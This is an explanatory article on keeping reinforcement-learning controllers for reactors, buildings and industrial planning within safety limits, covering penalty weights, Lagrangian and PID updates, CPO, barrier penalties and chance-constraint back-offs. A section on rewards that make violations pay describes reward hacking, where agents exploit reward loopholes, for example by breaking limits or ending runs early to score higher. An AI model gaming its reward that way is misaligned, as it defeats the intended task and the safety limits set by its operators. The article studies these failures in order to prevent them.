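A policy trained with a penalty for violations (λ = 1) had a violation probability of 0.0003 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0727 over 50 runs for a policy trained with the same standard algorithm to track concentration alone. MPC with a perfect model had a violation probability of zero.

The paper defines these figures as the share of runs in which the temperature left the band at any point, but they are most likely shares of time steps. They cannot be shares of 50 runs, because the smallest share above zero would be 1 in 50, or 0.02. But 50 runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, and 218 out of 3,000 is 0.0727, while 1 out of 3,000 is 0.0003.

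The penalized policy's single violating step was only 0.03% of all steps, but it means that one run in 50, or 2%, broke the limit. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to about 11%. The unpenalized policy's 218 violating steps must have fallen in at least four runs and could have been spread across all 50. The penalty reduced violating steps by a factor of about 200, but the resulting policy still did not meet the constraint at every step. It also tracked the concentration less well than MPC did, and Bloor and colleagues concluded that it could have been less cautious.

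### Penalty weights and the shadow price

The shape of the penalty affects whether a finite weight can prevent violations. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025), which plans production around changing electricity prices, penalizes violations of limits that apply throughout a run in proportion to the excess. For a limit on the final state, it squares the excess and starts applying the penalty before the end of the run so that the learner gets earlier feedback.

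Suppose each kelvin above the 327 K limit adds 2 units of reward. Economists and control engineers call this marginal gain the *shadow price* of the limit. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, a weight above 2 ensures that any excess lowers the net reward. With a squared penalty of weight λ, an excess of *x* kelvin adds 2*x* and subtracts λ*x*², so the net reward is highest at an excess of 1/λ. A weight of 100 leaves the reactor permanently 0.01 K too hot, and only an infinite weight would remove the excess. This excess may be harmless if the engineer has set the limit slightly low to allow for it, but the optimal policy still violates the limit as written.

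*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) measured a shadow price in simulated buildings. The controllers ran the heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and had to keep each room within a comfort band while using little energy. The mathematics is the same for a comfort band as for a safety limit. The paper first compared model predictive control (MPC) with a hard constraint on the predicted temperature to MPC with a penalty, using the same model and solver. The table gives the overall score with a penalty relative to the score with the hard constraint.

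| Penalty weight (W/K) | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | same | same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |

An engineer who tuned the penalty weight on the training scenarios would have chosen 10,000. That weight failed to carry over because the shadow price depends on the building and the climate. The score was 11.6% worse than with the hard constraint in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta. A weight above every building's shadow price would be safe to reuse, but it gives the same result as the hard constraint, which needs no weight.

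Chen and colleagues then trained neural-network policies with a fixed penalty. Its weight was about four times the shadow price they had measured with MPC, so the best possible policy should have kept to the comfort band, but training did not find that policy. The average comfort loss was 0.0057 per step after 400,000 training steps and 0.021 in two longer experiments of three million steps. When a model of the rooms corrected each action before the building received it, the loss stayed near 0.0001. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak, because all the rooms shared one reward and a violation in any single room had little effect on it. The study used one simulator and few training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

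### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that engineers should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, and their first argument is mathematical. Suppose the task is to make cos *x* as small as possible for angles between 0 and 90°, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°, where sin *x* is exactly 0.5 and cos *x* is 0.87. The penalized version minimizes

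$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

For any *c*, this curve is an arch over the interval, so its lowest point is at one end. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin *x* is twice its limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. At *c* = 1, both ends are minima. In Szepesvári's problem, the right policy was at least among those tied for best at the ideal weight, but here no weight makes 30° a minimum.

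The example depends on penalizing all of sin *x*, including the part that the limit allows. Suppose instead that the penalty applies only to the excess, as in *c* · max(0, sin *x* − 0.5). There is then no penalty up to 30°, so the best angle is at least 30°. Beyond 30° the curve is again an arch, so the only other candidate is 90°, where the penalty is *c*/2. Any *c* above 1.73 therefore gives exactly 30°, the correct answer. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical penalty methods from their criticism because those methods penalize only violations. Their mathematical argument applies to an expected-cost constraint with a fixed weight, because that weight penalizes every violating step, even those within the budget. It does not apply to a penalty like PC-Gym's, which starts at the limit.

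Their second argument, about tuning, applies to both kinds. A weight has no meaning of its own, because its effect depends on the units. If an engineer measures the excess in degrees Fahrenheit instead of kelvins, the same weight gives a penalty 1.8 times as large. Usually the only way to learn what a weight does is to train with it. In one of their examples, half of a neural network's connections had to be removed, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. Of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, 14 left the average at 54% or less and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Trial and error is also normal in building control. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind,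 Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

The third argument is that penalties weaken accountability. If someone raises a reactor's limit from 327 to 329 K, an inspector can see the change in the specification and ask about it. Lowering a penalty weight from 10 to 5 may let the temperature rise just as far, but it looks like routine tuning. For a limit that protects people, this argument seems the most serious of the three, because it would still apply even if someone found the perfect weight.

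Ramirez and colleagues allow several exceptions. A penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, such as smooth valve movements. A fixed weight can also be correct in convex problems, where any mixture of two acceptable solutions is acceptable and a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, but the engineer must know the weight's value. They also accept that penalties are simple and often adequate, and that constrained training can oscillate or produce a model that meets its limit only on the training data. Chen and colleagues found that MPC with a suitable penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28% when they re-scored their buildings with a comfort weight below the shadow price. With a penalty, as with softened limits in MPC, the controller can still choose an action when none satisfies the limit.

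### Rewards that make violations pay

The reward can also describe the wrong problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *reward hacking* for an agent that exploits a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. Its examples from control include a network controller that raises throughput by breaking its limits on delay, and a drone that earns rewards for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes an accelerator controller that maximizes how much of the beam gets through but ignores the limits on how far the beam may spread. All three examples are illustrations, not reports of incidents.

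Liebeskind and colleagues tested a similar penalty in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. The controller minimised energy use plus a weighted penalty for leaving the comfort band, and they tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, not heating at all gave the lowest total. Over two winter-season weeks, the house accumulated about 2,390 kelvin-hours outside the band, an average deviation of 7 K. MPC with the same objective also left the heating off at weights up to 0.07, so the fault lay in the objective rather than in reinforcement learning.

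Raising the weight solved that problem but increased energy use. At a weight of 2, the learned policies had 13 to 14 kelvin-hours of violation, compared with 59 for the house's conventional controller. Liebeskind and colleagues then trained one of the learning algorithms with a weight of 100. Violation fell to 3.8 kelvin-hours, but the policy used 47% more energy than at a weight of 2. No weight could have eliminated violations, because some runs began outside the band and the house had no cooling.

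A penalty can leave loopholes that are hard to see. One comes from a common safety measure, ending the simulated run as soon as the controller breaks a limit. Rewards for tracking a target are usually negative, so ending the run early lets the controller avoid all the negative rewards still to come. If poor tracking earns a reward of −0.01 per step and 50 steps remain, the controller avoids a total of −0.5 by ending the run, so it scores higher by breaking the limit unless the penalty is larger than 0.5. Bloor and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their runs continue after a violation.

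A gentler version of the same measure has a similar flaw. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a training method for robots that move and handle objects. The method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ rises towards 1 as the robot breaks its limits more severely. This works while the reward is positive, but when the reward is negative, a violation brings it closer to zero. For example, if the robot gains 2 for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, its total is −1. A violation that raises δ to 0.8 raises the total to −0.2, so the robot is better off breaking the limit. The paper proposes making every term in the reward zero or positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

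Increasing a penalty's weight does not address a hazard that the engineer left out of the reward. Suppose the reactor's reward penalizes temperatures above 327 K but not those below the lower limit of 321 K, because someone thought that limit only affected product quality. A heavier penalty encourages the policy to stay further from 327 K, most simply by running the reactor colder. Unreacted material then builds up, so the heavier penalty makes the plant less safe.

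Adding the missing term may require a measurement that the plant does not have. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller that ran stably on a real industrial energy system. Its designers withheld forecasts, heat output and energy consumption from the controller, although these signals were available, because industrial systems typically have few sensors. If a reactor has a thermometer but no sensor for unreacted material, the thermometer can read 324 K whether the tank is safe or holds a dangerous amount of that material. A policy that acts only on the current reading must respond the same way in both cases, however large the penalty.

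## How do constrained training methods keep the limit separate from the reward?

Constrained training methods take a cap on cost as an input, such as an average of at most 10 kg of emissions per run, and adjust the weight on that cost during training. The learner estimates reward and cost separately, so an engineer who wants a tighter limit changes the cap and leaves the reward alone. With a fixed penalty, the engineer has to guess which weight will keep the cost within the cap. Most of these methods constrain the expected cost, which is an average over runs.

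Kushwaha and colleagues describe how linear programming can solve the problem exactly, without training, when a plant has few states and a known model. The unknowns are how often each combination of state and action occurs. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the cap on cost becomes one more linear inequality. Continuous temperatures and flows make the problem far too large for this method, so algorithms have to approach the cap step by step.

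### One round of Lagrangian training

The most common approach looks for a policy π and a Lagrange multiplier λ that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,\big]$$

where *J* is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and *d* the cap. The multiplier acts as a price on each unit of cost. At any fixed price, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward *r* − λ*c*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop:

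1. Run the current policy many times and average the returns and costs.
2. Raise λ if the average cost is above the cap, and lower it if the cost is below.
3. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that increases the return minus λ times the cost.

The update in step 2 is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured average cost and $K_I$ sets how fast the price moves. Suppose the cap is 10 kg, $K_I$ is 0.25, and every extra kilogram of emissions earns the plant 3 units of reward. The multiplier starts at 3 and the current policy emits 14 kg per run. The new multiplier is 3 + 0.25 × (14 − 10) = 4. An extra kilogram now earns 3 and costs 4, so the policy update reduces emissions.

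Stooke and colleagues train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, because λ, the weight on cost, can change quickly, which would make predictions of the combined total out of date. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause too large a change in the policy.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a version of this loop converges to a policy that meets its cap. The proof requires λ to change ever more slowly relative to the policy, so that the policy has nearly finished adapting to one value of λ before λ changes. It also assumes that if no small change to the policy can reduce the cost, the cost is already within the cap. This assumption is hard to verify for a neural network.

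The adjustable multiplier was tested on six simulated robots, with average motor torque capped at 25%. Torque under the final policies ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the six were slightly over the cap. Fixed weights did worse. A weight of 0.1 left a swimming robot at 32.8% torque, while the same weight held a running robot to 13.9% but reduced its reward to about zero. With the adjustable multiplier, the running robot earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque.

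### Why the multiplier lags, and how PID control damps it

In the emissions example, λ started at the correct value, 3, and the first update moved it away. Suppose each policy update then changes average emissions by 3 − λ kilograms. The table shows 13 rounds of this loop alongside a second version that adds half of the current excess to the multiplier.

| Round | Emissions, standard update (kg) | λ | Emissions, with added term (kg) | λ |
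|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 13 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 |

By round 4, the standard version's emissions are under the cap, but λ is still 4.9 because it has accumulated the excesses from earlier rounds. The policy therefore keeps cutting emissions, down to 5.9 kg, and sacrifices reward unnecessarily. Then λ falls too far, and emissions climb back to 14 kg. Emissions over the first 12 rounds average 9.9 kg, which is within the cap, but half of the individual policies exceed it. Stopping training at round 12 would produce a policy that emits 13.7 kg.

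Stooke and colleagues recognized the standard update as the integral term of a PID controller. Integral control on its own is known for this behaviour. The multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, and they saw the same lag when training a simulated four-legged robot. They added the two missing terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the cap, *I* is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, which appears in the right half of the table, raises the penalty weight as soon as a violation starts and removes that increase as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term can raise the penalty weight while the cost is rising but still below the cap.

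The policy and multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring, with friction that comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. In the example, reward and emissions trade off along a straight line, so there is no friction, and the system never settles unless the proportional term adds some.

Stooke and colleagues tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and touching a hazard counts towards a limit. In most of the environments, the standard method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly. Raising $K_I$ reduced the oscillations, but at high values the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes and the returns fell. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of $K_I$ in all four environments where they compared the settings.

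Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method on their tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized problem with a single multiplier. It reports that the problem is worse when a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to each state, partly because the network can over-penalize safe states close to hazards.

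*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update rule that estimates all the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this rule. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier that exactly solves the standard problem is always either zero or its maximum. Their rule avoids jumps between these extremes, and it met the average-cost budget in all six settings they report. In several of them it also earned more than a human baseline, at a lower average cost.

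### Constrained Policy Optimization

With a multiplier, the policies that training passes through on the way may break the cap. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every one of them close to it. Their method, CPO, works out a new multiplier from scratch at each update. It does so by solving a small problem about the next change in the network's parameters, θ:

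$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

The vector *g* gives the direction in which the return rises fastest, and *b* does the same for the cost. *c* is the current cost minus the cap. The first constraint uses a linear approximation of the true cost, which is nonlinear. This approximation is reliable only near the current policy, so the second constraint confines the step to a *trust region*, in which the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old ones. The matrix *H* measures that closeness, and δ sets the size of the region.

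If the current policy emits 9 kg under a cap of 10, the algorithm may take any step within the region that it predicts will add at most 1 kg. If the policy emits 14 kg and no step in the region can remove more than 2 kg, the problem has no solution. CPO then makes a *recovery step*. It ignores the reward and moves as far as the region allows in the direction that cuts the cost fastest:

$$\theta = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\ H^{-1}b$$

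After either kind of step, the algorithm checks the result against the sampled data and shortens the step if necessary.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot. For the exact trust-region problem, before the straight-line approximation,

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest change, over all states, in expected total cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each time step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible total once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.07. The bound is therefore useful mainly as a reason to keep policy updates small.

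It also assumes exact averages, while the algorithm estimates them from a finite batch of runs. If a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost and its estimated gradient are both zero, so the cost constraint does not restrict the step. To leave a safety margin for errors, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned prediction of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments this almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

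"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its method, CPO, with a Lagrangian method on simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. In one task under the Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot behaved acceptably until around the 350th training round, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the simplest environments, but it could greatly reduce the reward.

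Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a study in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a trade-off between safety and reward on seven robot tasks. The probability that a run was safe ranged from 77% to 100% for CPO and from 45% to 86% for a Lagrangian method. But on the four tasks that involved pushing an object or reaching a goal, CPO's average reward was negative, so its policies were safer partly because they achieved little.

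### Penalties that start before the limit

A multiplier rises only after a violation has occurred. Two papers from 2025 instead shape the penalty so that it already affects the policy below the cap. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O. If *x* is the estimated cost minus the cap, the penalty is a weight η times

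$$\text{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Below the cap, the penalty is negative, so the policy earns a small bonus for staying clear of the limit. The bonus levels off at ηα, because one that kept growing would encourage the policy to do nothing. With α = 0.5, the bonus reaches 98% of its maximum when the cost is two units below the cap.

Hazra and colleagues state that the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one if η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. This is not quite right in the emissions example, where the optimal multiplier is 3 per kilogram. With η = 6, the best policy emits 9.65 kg rather than 10, because just under the cap, emitting less reduces the penalty by 6 per kilogram and the reward by only 3. The error is on the safe side, since emissions stay below the cap. Their second theorem does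 include a loss of optimality that grows with α.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three sets of simulated robots, all with a cap of 25. It had the lowest overall violations on two sets and came slightly behind the best method on the third. Two other methods got higher rewards on some running tasks but did not find policies within the cap. The team chose a different α for each set, from 0.1 to 1. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the rewards but led to frequent violations, so α still has to be tuned, like the weight in a fixed penalty.

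*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows ever more steeply towards the cap. For a constant τ, when the constrained quantity is *m* below the cap, the barrier has the same effect as a multiplier of 1/(τ*m*). With τ = 10, this multiplier is 0.1 at 1 kg below the cap, 1 at 100 g and 10 at 10 g. It has no lag because it depends only on the current distance from the cap, not on past violations. In the emissions example, where the correct multiplier is 3, the policy would settle about 33 g below the cap.

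A logarithmic barrier is undefined at or above the cap, so very close to the cap Yang and colleagues continue it as a straight line with slope τ. The penalty for each extra unit of the capped quantity therefore never exceeds τ. If breaking the limit earns more reward per unit than that, the barrier fails in the same way as a fixed penalty that is too small. They also add a bonus near the cap that steers exploration towards actions that add less to the capped quantity.

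Yang and colleagues tested their barrier method on four running tasks, with caps set at half the cost that an unconstrained policy incurs, and trained each method with six random seeds. The barrier method had the highest return on all four tasks and an average cost below every cap. A standard Lagrangian method exceeded three of the four caps. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, its average cost was 515 against a cap of 450, with a confidence interval of ±294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the barrier method. One other method, which uses a penalty, also stayed under all four caps but had lower returns.

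### SafeOR-Gym and planning problems in industry

All of these tests use robots, but *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments from industrial planning and control. They include scheduling production in a chemical plant, blending refinery streams, maintaining compressors in an air separation plant, and operating generators and batteries on a power grid. Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to start a generator, and one choice can limit the options many steps later. The case studies are deterministic, so a conventional optimization solver could find the best reward that satisfies every constraint.

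The team tested CPO, two Lagrangian methods, a penalty method called P3O, and OnCRPO, which switches between raising the reward and cutting the cost. The table shows results for eight environments, averaged over ten runs. Its reward and cost columns are for TRPOLag, a Lagrangian method with a trust region, which was one of the two best overall.

| Environment | Best possible reward | TRPOLag reward | TRPOLag cost | Algorithms with zero cost (of 5) |
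|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power system expansion | −268 | −352 | 0 | 3 |
| Supply chain inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 | 5 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Generator scheduling | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Grid batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 | 0 |
| Chemical scheduling | 364 | −12 | 71 | 0 |
| Chemical scheduling, variant | 364 | −11 | 71 | 0 |

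Only 9 of the 40 combinations of algorithm and environment achieved zero average constraint cost, and five of those were on the inventory task. Avoiding violations did not guarantee a good policy. In generator scheduling, the only algorithm that never broke a constraint had an operating cost 2.8 times the lowest possible. By Ramanujam and colleagues' looser standard, which allows a few violations and requires a reward within 35% of the best, at least one algorithm succeeded in four of the eight environments. On blending and both chemical scheduling tasks, every algorithm broke constraints and earned nothing or lost money.

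If a learned policy earns a higher reward than the solver's optimum, it has probably violated the constraints. In the power system task, one of the Lagrangian methods scored −19 with a constraint cost of 689,140, while the best possible score within the constraints was −268.

The solver had an advantage in this comparison because it had a complete model of each problem. But plants often have a model for planning, and here it made the difference between a feasible schedule and none. Chen and colleagues' newer tests on building energy, which used fixed penalties, also suggest that a model helps, because the learned policies kept to the comfort band only after a model had corrected their actions.

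### What a converged policy satisfies

Even when constrained training works perfectly, it produces a policy whose average cost is at or just below the cap. Some runs can still be very bad, as with the ten overheated reactors in 1,000 runs. Sootla and colleagues recorded the spread of costs while a simulated car learned to reach goals and avoid hazards. Under the PID-Lagrangian method, the average cost was 13.7 per run, but a tenth of the runs had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83. Their own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, had an average cost of 0.2 and zero cost in at least 99% of runs, with almost the same task performance.

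The *SB-TRPO* results show the same pattern in trained policies. On a similar car task, CPO's average cost was 13, within the cap of 25 that Hazra and colleagues used. If a safe run is one with zero cost, the 18% of runs that were not safe must have had an average cost of about 72.

Convergence also applies only to the final policy under the conditions it was trained in. In SafeOR-Gym, P3O's average cost changed substantially between the end of training and evaluation on several tasks, even though the environments stayed the same. In a plant, the conditions change too. If a new feedstock makes every batch dirtier, average emissions rise above the cap, and the installed policy can't increase the penalty in response because λ existed only during training.

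## How can a limit be made to hold through a whole run?

An operator starting a batch wants to know how likely it is to stay within its limits until the end. A cap on average cost does not give that probability, and a probability per time step can be misleading. Suppose the stirred-tank reactor has a 99% chance of staying below 327 K at each of its 60 steps. Only 55% of runs stay below the limit throughout if errors at different steps are independent (0.99⁶⁰), but 99% do if a single error lasts the whole run.

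A joint chance constraint directly sets the probability that a limit holds through the whole run, and it can cover several limits. Formulations differ in what the probability covers. In PC-Gym, Bloor and colleagues set a separate chance constraint for each limit at each step, which makes 120 constraints for a reactor with two limits. Their 2025 survey uses "joint" for a constraint that covers all the limits at one time step. An engineer who reads "99%" in a paper therefore has to check whether it applies to each step or the whole run.

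### How much margin the reactor needs

To meet a chance constraint, engineers tighten the limit by a margin called a back-off. The controller keeps the *expected* temperature at least *b* below the limit, so that the actual temperature has room to vary:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_t] + b \le 327$$

Suppose the actual temperature differs from the expected one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 K. A normal error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so limiting the risk to 1% per step requires a back-off of about 2.3 K.

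The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is usually used to limit the risk over the whole run to 1%. The probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the 1% can be divided among the steps. With 60 steps and an equal division, each step gets 0.0167%, and the back-off rises to about 3.6 K.

Widening the margin by 1.3 K cuts the risk per step by a factor of 60, but the reactor's allowed band is only 6 K wide, from 321 to 327 K, and the lower limit needs a margin too. With 2.3 K at each end, the expected temperature can still move within a range of about 1.3 K. With 3.6 K at each end, the margins add up to 7.2 K, which is more than the whole band. Even a controller that kept the expected temperature at exactly 324 K would leave the band in about 15% of runs if the errors were independent. To reduce that to 1%, the plant would have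 to cut the standard deviation to about 0.8 K, through better measurement or tighter control, and still run at the midpoint.

The union bound is almost exact for independent errors but gives a larger back-off than needed when errors persist. If the same error lasts the whole run, a back-off of 2.3 K is enough for the upper limit. Errors on real plants often persist, for example when the reaction rate in the model is slightly wrong. This is a good reason to estimate the whole-run probability by simulating complete runs, as three of the four methods below do. All four methods date from 2020 to 2024 and come from overlapping groups of researchers centred on Imperial College London.

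### Tuning the back-offs together with the policy

The right back-off depends on how much the temperature varies, which depends on the policy, which in turn changes when the back-off does. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, therefore tuned the two together:

1. Train a policy with no back-offs.
2. Simulate 1,000 runs. For each limit and time step, set an initial back-off equal to the gap between the average value and a high quantile.
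3. Multiply each limit's back-offs by a scaling factor, retrain the policy with a penalty that starts at the tightened limit, and count the clean runs in a new simulation.
4. Choose new scaling factors by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the most promising values to try next. Repeat from step 3.

The search looks for the smallest back-offs that pass a statistical test. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs stay within the limit throughout, no more than two of the 1,000 simulated runs may fail. That confidence applies to a single test, but the search needed up to 13 rounds in these experiments. If 13 inadequate policies each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 13%. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs would remove this problem.

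The test system was a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a pigment called phycocyanin. The controller sets the light and the nitrate inflow every 20 hours for ten days. It must keep the nitrate concentration below 800 mg/L and the product-to-biomass ratio below 11 mg/g. Petsagkourakis and colleagues first used the known equations with uncertain parameters, then a model learned from only eight simulated batches.

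### Predicting the worst violation still to come

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, used back-offs in a method called Q-learning. In Q-learning, a neural network estimates the return that will follow from each action in each state, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. Pan and colleagues added a second network for each limit, which predicts the worst value of the constraint from now until the end of the run:

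$$\hat g_t = \max_{t' \ge t}\, g(s_{t'})$$

A network trained on complete runs can learn to recognise states outside the viability kernel, such as the reactor at 326 K with a lot of unreacted material. The controller then considers only actions whose predicted worst constraint value, plus a back-off, is at most zero, and chooses the one with the highest estimated return.

The back-off is needed because the network learns something close to a typical outcome, and many runs turn out worse than that. Pan and colleagues adjusted the back-offs using 1,000 simulated runs and measured violation rates across 400. They used the same bioreactor and a harder system, a reactor with a heat-producing reaction that had to stay within limits of 420 K and 800 litres.

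| Study and simulated system | Tolerated share of bad runs | Bad runs without back-offs | Bad runs with back-offs | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis, bioreactor, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | −2% |
| Petsagkourakis, bioreactor, learned model | 5% | 76% | 3% | −11% |
| Pan, bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | −2% |
| Pan, reactor with 420 K limit | 10% | 44% | 9% | −22% |

Back-offs greatly reduced violations in all four cases, but the resulting loss in performance varied a lot. With back-offs, the 420 K reactor would lose more than a fifth of its product and still break a limit in one batch out of 11. Pan and colleagues describe its temperature limit as a safety limit, and a 10% risk of violation would be far too high for a limit that protects people. The 95% confidence interval from 400 runs extends to about 12%, so the test does not confirm that even the 10% target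 was met.

MPC did worse, with 53% of runs bad on the bioreactor and 66% on the 420 K reactor. That is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the MPC used the nominal parameters and had no back-offs. Back-offs are standard in stochastic MPC, which accounts for uncertainty, so a fair test would give them to both controllers. Pan and colleagues also found that their method was faster, taking 0.03 seconds per action against 0.4 for MPC, but this hardly matters when the controller acts every 24 minutes.

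### Margins from the model's own uncertainty

A violation rate measured in simulation is only as accurate as the simulator. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, tried to account for model errors as well as process disturbances. They trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, on 32 simulated batches of microalgae that produce lutein, another pigment. The variance is larger where there is little data.

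They used the variance in two ways. The reward includes a penalty for entering regions where the model is uncertain, so the policy has less incentive to exploit the model's mistakes. The variance also sets the back-off for each limit:

$$b = \xi\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\ \sigma$$

σ is the predicted standard deviation of the constrained quantity, ι is the risk allowed for that limit, and ξ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. With ξ = 1, the formula follows from the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Mowbray and colleagues allowed a total risk of 0.1% and divided it among three limits, which gives a back-off of 55 standard deviations. They consider such margins too conservative in practice, so they tuned ξ by Bayesian optimization. Once ξ is below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees the allowed risk, and the evidence for safety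 again comes from simulated runs. They also did not divide the risk among the six time steps, so even with ξ = 1 the formula bounds the risk at each step rather than over the whole run.

In the final test, the policy ran on the original equations, which stood in for the real plant, and broke no limit in 500 runs. That result is still compatible with a true violation rate of 0.6%, six times the 0.1% target. Confirming the target at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. The policy scored about 8% lower on the production objective than plans optimized in advance without regard to uncertainty, but those plans stayed within the limits in only 5–7% of runs.

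MPC without back-offs stayed within the constraints throughout only 14.8% of its runs and often could not find a feasible action. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark does not represent the best stochastic MPC. They also do not determine how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from the Gaussian process.

### Choosing each action by constrained optimization

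The fourth method suits limits that engineers can write down exactly, such as the capacity of a warehouse. In 2024, Radu Burtea and Calvin Tsay applied it to inventory in supply chains. According to a survey by Bloor and colleagues, the controller learns a value network by Q-learning, then solves an optimization problem at every step to find the action with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy the known constraints. The software package OMLT translates the trained network into a form the solver can use.

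This is possible because many networks consist of simple units that output *y* = max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If *x* always lies between −*M* and *M*, an exact description needs only linear inequalities and one yes-or-no variable *z*:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x + M(1-z), \qquad y \le Mz$$

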